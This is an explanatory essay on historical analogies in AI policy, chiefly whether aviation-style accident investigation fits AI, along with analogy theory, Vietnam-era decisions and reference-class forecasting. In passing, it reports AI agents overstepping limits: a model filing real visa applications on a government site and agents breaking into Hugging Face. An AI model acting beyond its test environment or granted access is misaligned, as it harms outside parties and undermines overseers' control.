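# Reasoning from historical analogies about AI, and where AI breaks precedent

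## What an argument from historical analogy claims

An argument from historical analogy identifies what a past technology or episode has in common with something in the present, then concludes that something else true of the past case will be true now, or that someone should make it true. People who debate policy on artificial intelligence (AI) often use such arguments, partly because AI has a short record of its own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain and nuclear fission among the things writers have compared AI to, and notes that comparisons to nuclear power, the internet and aviation are common in work on governance.

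An argument from historical analogy draws a lesson about a present matter, the target case, from a past technology or episode, the source case. Here the target case is AI or some part of it. One common argument is that aviation became safe by investigating accidents, so AI will too. Its source case is aviation, and it relies on unstated similarities between aviation and AI: both are complicated technologies, companies sell both to the public, and both sometimes fail in ways that hurt people. It also makes a causal claim, that investigating accidents made flying safe. The lesson is that AI will become safe in the same way. In everyday use, people name only the two cases and the lesson, which is unfortunate because the argument depends mostly on the causal claim.

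Some advocates do say that aviation became safer by investigating accidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, credits much of aviation's safety record to the practice of archiving and analysing past accidents. Michelle Sipics, who wrote an incident-investigation framework for Utah's AI office, makes a weaker claim that is far easier to defend. In StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, she says that aviation safety has improved for decades and that "one of the reasons for that is the dedication to investigating incidents".

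### Why counting likenesses proves little

Counting similarities and differences is an unreliable way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill held a version of the view that it works, arguing that each resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives several cases where this method fails. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well carry living creatures, as Earth does, but the similarities he listed had little to do with what makes a planet habitable. In another case, "is the same colour as", said of swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments, since both relations are reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Yet the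 fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do.

The encyclopedia's legal example is closer to policy. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The courts extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair caused a lift to fall, but refused to extend it to a case in which a defective crane injured a workman. In most respects, a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is. But the rule depended on whether the victim could inspect the object beforehand, and the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

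A long list of similarities can be a good reason to look further, even when no known cause ties them to the property being inferred. The best example is from 1749, when Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no cause that tied them to a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal, but guessed correctly that lightning had this one too. Franklin ended his list by calling for an experiment, but a government deciding how to treat a new technology usually has to act before anything like an experiment is available.

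### Hesse, Bartha and the causal link

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the standard layout for such an argument, using labels from John Maynard Keynes. The source case goes in one column and the target case in another. Known similarities make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and the argument's conclusion always comes from these features. In the aviation example, the positive analogy includes the fact that failures harm people. The negative analogy includes the fact that engineers design an aircraft part by part, while an automatic process shapes an AI model. Whether investigating AI failures lowers the failure rate belongs to the neutral analogy until someone has tried it.

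Each row of Hesse's table pairs similar features of the two cases, and the features within a column are mostly related by cause. She required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source case, to the feature that the argument carries over, and that the known differences include nothing essential to that connection. Physicists once reasoned fruitfully about heat as though it were a fluid. But a flowing fluid keeps its quantity and heat turned out not to, so the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard. She also required observable similarities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia rejects as too narrow a demand. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as one system of relations that holds across different things, whether or not they resemble each other, so a chatbot's lack of physical resemblance to an aircraft doesn't count against the aviation argument.

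In his 2010 account of analogical arguments, the philosopher Paul Bartha starts with how features are connected within each case, rather than with the similarities between cases, and sets two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the outcome. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference to break it. Bartha allows several kinds of connection, including a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. In policy arguments the connection is nearly always causal, so the shared features have to be the ones that produced the outcome.

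Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. Galileo saw depressions on the moon that resembled seas on Earth. The causal link in the source case was sound, since water does make seas on Earth, but the moon has no seas. For Norton, each analogy depends on a particular fact about the two systems, which somebody has to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this leaves most analogical arguments without useful criteria. The dispute matters less for arguments about AI than it might seem to, because Hesse and Bartha show which facts to ask for, and on either view somebody has to check those facts in both cases.

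### Predicting, prescribing and persuading

A speaker can use the same comparison to predict an outcome, prescribe a policy or persuade an audience, and a comparison good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

A prediction ("AI will become safe") needs the most support. The causal claim must be right about the source case, the same causes must be present or emerging in the target case, and nothing new may block them. A single source case also cannot show how often the outcome follows. Estimating that requires a reference class, which is a set of sufficiently similar past cases.

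A prescription ("governments should set up an accident investigator for AI") can still be sound when AI lacks a cause that was present in the precedent, provided that someone can supply it. The lack of an AI investigator therefore weakens the prediction but supports the prescription. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents. Such a proposal needs evidence that the measure helped in the source case, that somebody has the power to copy it, and that it is worth its cost compared with the alternatives. Even a comparison that fails can be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* counts the discovery that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI as a lesson in its own right.

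An analogy persuades only if the audience knows the source case and thinks well of it. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of federal tracking complains that the government typically learns about AI failures from the media, "but aviation doesn't work that way". The comparison is effective even though it makes no causal claim. This is reasonable when the conclusion is modest. Darwin said he compared natural selection with the work of breeders only to show that the idea deserved investigation. It becomes a problem when people treat such a comparison as if it settled the matter. "AI will too" is phrased as a forecast, but people who say it generally want a policy.

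### What the AI side of the comparison consists of

Testing the aviation argument requires knowing how AI systems are built and shared. Most current debate concerns large language models, which are programs that produce text, including computer code. Each model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, feed in a passage of text, have the model predict what comes next and measure how far off the prediction was. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training consists mainly of repeating this step over an enormous quantity of text. Later rounds make the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that people or automatic tests rate highly. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. The finished weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can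 copy. An open-weight model is one that its developer lets anyone download and run.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools with little supervision. Software gives the model a task, carries out the instruction in the model's output, such as opening a web page or running a program, and returns the result to the model. This cycle then repeats. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that the developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them.

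Anthropic is one of a small group of leading AI companies. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) lists it with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of a voluntary safety agreement at the White House in September 2026. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and the other five are the best-known American AI developers. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also train large models and publish the weights of many of them.

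### Aviation's accidents, condition by condition

The safety record in the source case, commercial aviation, is real. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, reports 85 accidents, four of them fatal, on 38 million commercial flights in 2025. Over the past decade, the rate improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million, according to the airlines' trade association, as cited in Cyprus Mail's *Rising satellite interference highlights need for tech backup in air travel* (2026).

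The causal claim, that accident investigation made flying safer, is harder to establish. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, produced 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, restricted helicopter traffic near the airport and cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, later raising the limit to 30. *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (UA.News, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the FAA said controllers near congested airports now had to separate helicopters and aeroplanes by radar instead of by sight. An accident can in this way lead to rules for later flights. But accident counts do not separate the effect of investigation from that of better engines, radar and pilot training, some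 of which investigations themselves prompted. The evidence supports little more than Sipics's claim that investigation is "one of the reasons" flying became safer.

Investigation could do its part in aviation because certain conditions held, and the argument about AI depends on each of them.

Aviation accidents were frequent enough to give investigators a steady supply of failures and let them see whether a remedy worked. US civil aviation, including private flying, had 1,507 accidents in 2010 and 1,201 in 2024, according to NTSB figures cited in Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. Everyday AI harms are also frequent enough to study. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites reports ranging from patrol robots warding off homeless people to a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. A catastrophe that has never happened gives investigators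 nothing to study, and reports about chatbots make up for that only if the causes are the same. Aviation has a milder form of this problem. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) invokes normal accident theory, which implies that severe failures of complex systems are inevitable over time. Aviation's record is some evidence against taking the theory too strictly. If the theory does hold for AI, investigation can prevent repeats but cannot be relied on to prevent the first accident of each kind.

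An aircraft does one job, and a crash usually happens in one place and is soon over. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) observes that aviation accidents share a well-defined operational context, whereas people can apply intelligent systems in any context. What an investigator learns from a hiring program may therefore be useless to a hospital. An agent with internet access can also carry a failure out of the setting where it began, as with Anthropic's visa forms. The analogy with aviation is stronger when it is applied to a narrower kind of AI failure. For instance, agents acting outside their test environments are a fairly uniform kind of failure at a handful of companies, so one company's findings could well help another.

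Plane crashes left records that investigators could study. For AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the counterparts of flight data: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. AI could be better placed than aviation here, because software can easily log its own actions. But the developer holds the logs, and even a complete list of an agent's steps may not explain why it took them. Records also have to reach other people, and aviation is an imperfect model for this. Safety advocates in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) say that national agencies have not published enough accident reports.

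An airliner design can stay in service for decades, with hundreds of near-identical aircraft flying at once, so a fault that investigators take a year to find can still be fixed in the rest of the fleet. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, and a finding about one model's weights may arrive when hardly anyone still uses them. Findings about things that change more slowly, such as the barriers around a test environment or the permissions an agent receives, would stay useful longer. Infostart reports that Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering faults. If he is right, the argument from aviation is stronger than the turnover of models suggests.

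Aviation also had an independent investigator. Congress charges the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Aerocorner's *What Is the NTSB?* says the board began inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and left it in 1975. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Investigators also stay out of questions of blame. Under a European rule cited in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), information from a major aviation inquiry may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or sue organisations, which gives witnesses a reason to talk.

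AI has little independent investigation of this kind. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Californian officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent external investigation. On this condition, the analogy fails for now as a prediction but is stronger as a prescription, because a legislature can create an investigator. On 18 November 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to create one, the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. It would review major cyber incidents but have no enforcement powers and no say over liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers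 Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

An investigator like the NTSB can only make recommendations, and someone else has to act on them. A National Academies review concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army had not sufficiently identified and addressed recurring collision risks before the Washington disaster. ICAO lists resolving known safety issues among the greatest weaknesses of national aviation authorities. Aviation at least has regulators that can ground an aircraft or change a rule. An American AI board that copied only the NTSB would send many of its recommendations to companies free to decline them.

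## How decision-makers pick analogies, and whether the choice follows their prior views

Someone who compares AI to aviation and asks for an accident investigator would probably ask for something else if they had compared it to nuclear weapons or electricity. People may reason from a precedent to a policy, or they may already want the policy and look for a precedent that supports it. If they usually start from the policy, a comparison's popularity mainly reflects what its users already believed and is poor evidence that the comparison is sound. Most of the research on this concerns foreign policy, where officials left records of their private discussions. Studies of AI are fewer and newer, and they don't settle whether the precedent or the policy comes first.

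### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong made the best-known case that analogies affect decisions. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong argues that leaders use them for six tasks. Analogies help leaders define the situation, assess the stakes and identify possible responses. They also help leaders judge each option's chance of success, its morality and its dangers.

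Khong tested this account on America's 1965 decisions to fight in Vietnam, using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. He focused on three precedents. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and American officials remembered it as proof that giving in to an aggressor invites more aggression. In Korea, the United States intervened in 1950 and saved the South from the communist North, but China entered the war when American-led forces approached its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communist forces defeated a French garrison, and France soon gave up its war in Indochina.

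By late July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had five options. He could bomb North Vietnam with the full strength of the air force, withdraw, keep the existing troops there, call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing, or send the troops his commanders wanted without mobilising. He chose the last. The Munich analogy counted against withdrawal and Dien Bien Phu counted in favour of it, but Munich gave no reason to prefer one kind of war to another. Korea fits the decision most closely, because it suggested both that intervention could save South Vietnam and that too much force could bring in China. Khong's argument is strongest here, since a general hostility to communism would explain why Johnson intervened but not why he held back.

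Still, China bordered North Vietnam and had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, so officials could have worried about provoking China without thinking of Korea. The Korean analogy closely fits the decision, but that doesn't prove officials needed the analogy to reach it.

Private records are better evidence than public statements, because officials who used analogies only to persuade the public would have had little use for them in private. In a later article, *Beware of Munich* (2021), Khong quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself that read "To give in = another Munich". Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, but failed to persuade him. The note makes it hard to believe that Johnson used the analogy only to persuade the public. But people also justify decisions to themselves, so the note doesn't show that he would have withdrawn if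 he had never heard of Munich.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the main official to argue from the French defeat in Vietnam. He had worked as a lawyer for the French government, and that experience probably gave him both his doubts about the war and the analogy he used against it. If so, the two went together although neither produced the other. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, already favoured a larger American effort. He replied in June 1965 with a memo that compared France's position in 1954 with America's in 1965 and concluded that they were not fundamentally alike.

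### Evidence that the choice comes first

The rival view is that politicians decide on other grounds and then pick an analogy to defend the decision. Taylor and Rourke tested this in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (1995), using Congress's 1991 decision on how to respond to Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. Supporters of war could cite Munich, and opponents could cite Vietnam. They concluded that ideology and party determined the members' choices, and that the analogies were mostly justifications added afterwards.

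This finding and Khong's could both be right about the people they cover. Members of Congress could vote for or against authorising force and had to explain their votes in public, while Johnson's advisers were choosing among several kinds of war, mostly in private. An analogy can more easily affect the advisers' kind of decision, because party and ideology rarely determine how many troops to send or which targets to bomb.

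Another reason for suspicion is that presidents have left Munich out when it was inconvenient. According to Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War*, American leaders avoided mentioning it in crises where they saw a greater risk of war with the Soviet Union or China. Eisenhower, for example, did not invoke it over the Hungarian uprising or the Suez crisis. Perhaps presidents cited Munich when they wanted to intervene anyway, but the risk of war with a nuclear power was also a real difference from 1938, and a president reasoning carefully might have dropped the comparison because of it. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* goes further and argues that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already. That is too strong as a general claim, given how much of the Vietnam evidence comes from private papers.

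The occupation of Iraq in 2003 shows that an analogy can justify a decision already made and still reflect how officials think. Officials in the George W. Bush administration often compared rebuilding Iraq to rebuilding Germany after 1945. In *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003*, David and Prémont accept earlier findings that officials used the comparison publicly to justify a war they had already decided on, but add that this does not explain why they chose Germany. Vietnam, the 1991 Gulf War and the Balkans were all more recent, and some outside critics suggested Britain's unhappy experience in Iraq in the 1920s. David and Prémont attribute the choice more to the officials' mindset than to political usefulness. The Second World War mattered a great deal to Bush and his advisers, and Germany and Japan were among the few successful examples available.

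The comparison then affected what officials did. They modelled the removal of members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party on denazification, and according to earlier studies that David and Prémont review, they did the same with the decision to dissolve the Iraqi army. An American adviser recalled that on a flight to Baghdad in spring 2003, every colleague who was awake was reading about the occupations of Germany and Japan, and none about Iraq. This suggests that they weren't using the analogy only to persuade voters. Much of the evidence is weak because it comes from memoirs by officials who had reason to present their mistakes as honest ones. It still suggests that an analogy chosen partly to defend a decision can shape later decisions, including bad ones.

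### Gilovich's experiment

Historical cases can't show what a decision-maker would have done without the analogy, but an experiment can, at least for a small and artificial decision. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, gave 42 political science undergraduates an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small, weaker neighbour, and asked them what the United States should do. The strategic situation was the same in every version, but incidental details differed. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars, the expected attack was a "Blitzkrieg" and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, they fled in small boats, the attack was a "Quickstrike" and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state.

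Students who read the version with reminders of the Second World War recommended a more interventionist response than those who read the version with reminders of Vietnam, even though the reminders had no bearing on whether intervention would work. Gilovich found a similar effect among people making judgments in their own field. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate hypothetical players, and they gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

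The samples were small, and the students had nothing at stake in an imaginary crisis. But they did not choose which version they read, so differences in their prior views probably don't explain the result. An analogy can therefore change what someone recommends even when it doesn't support a preference they already had. The effect may well be weaker among officials who have argued about an issue for years. It is probably strongest when a question is new and people have no settled opinion, which until recently was true of most legislators dealing with AI. Words such as "proliferation" and "arms race" could then act as Gilovich's cues did, reminding people of nuclear weapons before anyone has argued that AI resembles them. Nobody seems to have run Gilovich's experiment with AI as the subject.

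### A working method, and the swine flu decision of 1976

The historian Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers tend to take the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits (recounted in Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, 2024). May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later taught officials a way to avoid this, which they published in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before discussing any precedent, decision-makers sort the facts of the present situation into known, unclear and presumed. Then they list how each precedent that comes up resembles the present case and how it differs. They sort the facts first because people with a vivid precedent in mind tend to assume things about the present that nobody has yet established.

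One of their main examples was the American response to swine flu. In early 1976 an army recruit died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and laboratories found a flu virus that resembled the presumed cause of the 1918 pandemic. About a dozen other soldiers had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested that several hundred had caught it. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn. No pandemic came, and the government suspended the programme in December after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

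In March, officials knew that a new strain had spread among soldiers at one base and that one of them had died. They did not know whether the virus would spread further, or how dangerous it would be if it did. Many presumed that it would behave like the virus of 1918. Scientists thought this was a real possibility but could not put a number on it. David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, nevertheless wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus was coming back and was projected to kill a million Americans.

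Listing the similarities and differences between the 1976 swine flu and the 1918 flu would have slowed the US decision to vaccinate the whole population. The viruses were similar, and few people under fifty had any immunity. But in 1918 doctors had no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu, and armies were moving infected men around the world. Officials also remembered the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, when most of the vaccine arrived too late to help. That was a good reason to manufacture a vaccine early, but a much weaker reason to begin injecting people before anyone had seen the virus spread.

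Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the government's advisory committee, asked what evidence would make the committee change its mind about vaccinating everyone at once, and whether the government could stockpile the vaccine in the meantime. Neustadt and May made "Alexander's question" a regular part of their method. The question is also a good test for motivated reasoning, because someone who chose an analogy to support a fixed position will have trouble naming a fact that would count against it.

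Neustadt and May assessed the swine flu episode knowing how it ended, but in March 1976 the case for speed looked better than it did later. Listing likenesses and differences also doesn't protect someone who writes the list to reach a particular answer. In his memo on France and Vietnam, Bundy compared likenesses and differences and recommended ignoring the precedent that turned out to be the better guide.

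### Which people choose which comparison for AI

Decision-makers have many analogies to choose from. In *AI is Like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed 55 analogies for AI and did not claim the list was complete. He argued that analogies can matter at several stages, from how developers design a technology to how legislatures and courts respond to it.

Prominent speakers tend to choose analogies that match their views on risk. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded several AI companies, has called AI "the new electricity" for about a decade. In 2015, before that phrase became his slogan, he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that rejects forecasts of imminent superintelligence, also compares AI to electricity and the internet. The internet analogy also appeals to people who want light regulation,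 because the American government largely left companies to develop the internet in the 1990s. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who makes this argument about AI, defended "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book, long before ChatGPT.

People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to compare AI to nuclear weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky began warning about advanced AI in the early 2000s and now often makes the comparison, as does the physicist Max Tegmark. Others compare AI to a new form of life. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it an alien intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested in 2024 thinking of it as a "new digital species". Ng, Thierer and Yudkowsky all held their views on the risk, or on regulation, well before their comparisons became familiar, which is some evidence that the view comes before the analogy.

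This is weak evidence, though, because these are famous people whom journalists quote partly for their striking comparisons, so we can infer little from them about ordinary researchers or officials. The pattern also has many exceptions. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, while building AI as fast as he can. People who want the United States to race ahead on AI also use the nuclear comparison when they call for a Manhattan Project. We can therefore infer from a nuclear comparison that the speaker thinks the stakes are high, but not which policy they want.

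One person can also use different comparisons for different questions. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology when discussing catastrophic risk, to the Industrial Revolution when discussing work and productivity, and to personal computers and the internet when discussing adoption. If this is common, part of the link between analogy and attitude comes from the questions people work on, rather than from choosing analogies to fit their views. People who worry about catastrophe spend more time on questions for which nuclear weapons are a natural comparison, and people who study productivity have good reason to think about electricity.

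People who choose a historical analogy also have to decide where its story ends. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, say that commentators on AI too often rely on one episode, usually the Manhattan Project or the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. At Asilomar, biologists recommended safeguards for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and many people cite the meeting as proof that scientists can govern themselves. Aidinoff and Kaiser continue the story to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents and officials held months of public hearings before the city adopted stricter rules than the federal government's. They conclude that scientists' own rules were only a small part of the answer. They recommend using several analogies and paying attention to where each one fails. This is good advice, but people still have to choose which analogies to use. Aidinoff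 and Kaiser chose nuclear secrecy, biotechnology and forensic science, and they find in all three that it was not enough for experts to police themselves.

### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public system on some mathematics and coding tests. Within a week the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The shock led the United States to create NASA and a military research agency, and to spend heavily on science education.

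In a 2023 essay, written before R1 existed, Andreessen argued that companies should build AI as fast as they could and that the greatest danger was China getting ahead. The Sputnik comparison suited that argument well. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had earlier used it from the Chinese side, to describe how a Google program's victories over leading Go players in 2016 and 2017 affected China.

Neustadt and May's method of separating what is known, unclear and presumed is useful here. Observers knew how R1 scored and that DeepSeek had published its weights. The company had also reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Its total spending and supply of advanced chips were unclear. Many people presumed that China had caught up or had found a way to do without expensive hardware. R1 also differs from Sputnik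 in an obvious way, since any American company could download and study R1, whereas the Soviet Union did not give its rocket designs to American engineers in 1957.

People who speak of a "Sputnik moment" seldom mention that Sputnik also fed American fears of a "missile gap", and that by 1961 satellite photographs had shown the gap was in America's favour. Someone who already distrusted talk of a race could use the same precedent to argue for calm. When a precedent can support opposite policies this easily, the speaker's prior view probably decides which one they use it to defend.

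### What surveys and experiments show

The best evidence on the public comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). For *From Tools to Thieves*, they collected more than 12,000 responses over twelve months from a nationally representative American sample and identified 20 dominant metaphors for AI. They used language models to score how human, warm and competent each response made AI sound. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 per cent in their willingness to adopt it.

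That link is substantial, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained and does not show the direction of causation. Someone may distrust AI because it seems like a thief, or call it a thief because they already distrust it. Losing work to a chatbot could also produce both. Most of the answers were everyday images rather than historical precedents, and trust is different from a belief about catastrophic risk. No comparable survey seems to have asked AI researchers or officials which past technology they would compare AI to and matched the answers to their estimates of risk.

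A few experiments show that comparisons can change attitudes. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe et al., 2020), 260 people worked with what they believed was an AI assistant. Only the description varied, leading some participants to expect something like a toddler and others something like a trained professional. People rated the assistant more highly when the description had led them to expect less. The metaphor caused the difference, but participants were judging a product, not a policy.

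The closest experiments on historical analogies and policy are about foreign affairs. Blair and colleagues ran three, with 4,444 Americans in total, randomly varying whether a president used a historical analogy to justify a decision. On average, the analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It worked better than an appeal to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications such as expert advice. Much of its effect may therefore come from giving a reason at all, rather than from the use of history. The peer-reviewed version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, likewise reports that analogies increased public confidence in leaders' decisions.

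Prior views can limit an analogy's power to persuade. Blair and colleagues cite a study in Chile that compared police brutality to repression under the Pinochet dictatorship. The comparison increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to support it, such as those on the left. An analogy between AI and nuclear weapons might similarly make worried people more worried without changing anyone else's views.

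No study appears to have settled whether people's views on AI risk shape the analogies they choose or the analogies shape their views. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's views and then run two experiments. The first would randomly assign people a comparison, such as electricity or nuclear weapons, and test whether their views changed. The second would give people new evidence about the risk and then let them choose their own comparison. If views changed little in the first experiment and choices changed a lot in the second, that would be good evidence that people mostly pick analogies to fit their views.

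## Choosing the past cases to compare with AI

One way to depend less on a favourite precedent is to take a reference class of past cases and find the base rate, the share of them that had the outcome in question. But any new case belongs to many classes, and their base rates differ. This is the reference class problem. Collecting more data on each class doesn't solve it, because the data can't show which class to use.

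In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be correct, and a doctor with a tubercular English patient would then have equally strong reasons to send him there and to keep him at home. Records of tubercular English people in Madeira would resolve the conflict, but the doctor may not have any. Forecasters are in the same position with AI. It is arguably a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. It may also be a weapon, and some people expect it to become a rival more capable than humans, but nobody has records of past cases that were all three.

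Philosophers usually treat this as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects accounts of probability as logical support, physical tendency or degree of belief. Some versions of these accounts escape it, but only by saying so little about which probabilities to hold that they no longer explain why probability should guide action. Hájek offers a partial solution, which is to take conditional probability as basic. The patient then has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no "true" probability besides these. This removes the puzzle about what the probability is, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't tell the doctor which of the two to act on. Likewise, "the base rate for AI" is incomplete until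 someone names the class, and naming one doesn't show that it is the right one.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Insurers do roughly this when they sort customers by age and health. But narrowing the class for AI soon leaves only AI, and Venn's doctor has two classes, neither narrower than the other. According to a University of Kent blog, a 2009 law article by Edward Cheng proposes using standard statistical tests to compare how well classes predict. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions made together but cannot solve it for an individual case. Such tools are therefore more useful to a bank with a million loans than to a government forecasting the effects of AI.

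### Reference class forecasting for railways and roads

Base rates have been most clearly useful in practice in construction. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped a team write a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known the relevant facts all along, but hadn't used them when he considered only his own project.

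Reference class forecasting makes a routine of that question. A planner first chooses a class of completed projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new one. The planner then finds the distribution of outcomes in the class, such as how far each project exceeded its budget, and places the new project in that distribution. Last comes any adjustment for what is special about the project. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) includes a step for correcting the planner's intuitive estimate, which usually lies too far on the optimistic side of the class average. In simple form:

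corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r measures how well such intuitions have predicted results before, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Suppose past railways overran by 45 per cent on average, the planner expects 15 per cent, and r is 0.2. The planner's opinion then lowers the estimate only slightly, to 39 per cent.

Flyvbjerg found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He used such records to calculate how much planners should add to a budget to correct for these overruns. A British rail project needed an extra 40 per cent for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance.

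Edinburgh's tram shows how much the choice of class can matter. In 2004 the promoter of one line estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for risk and optimism. Reviewers applied the rail figures and found that the line needed £400 million to have an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget. According to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018), planners then classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category that consisted of three road projects in the dataset they used. The final business case of 2007 added only 15 per cent and claimed 90 per cent confidence that this would be enough. The project overran by 52 per cent in real terms, well within the range for railways. Flyvbjerg was judging planners who had departed from his own method, and one project can't prove that the rail distribution is correct, but treating a tram as a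 road was plainly a mistake.

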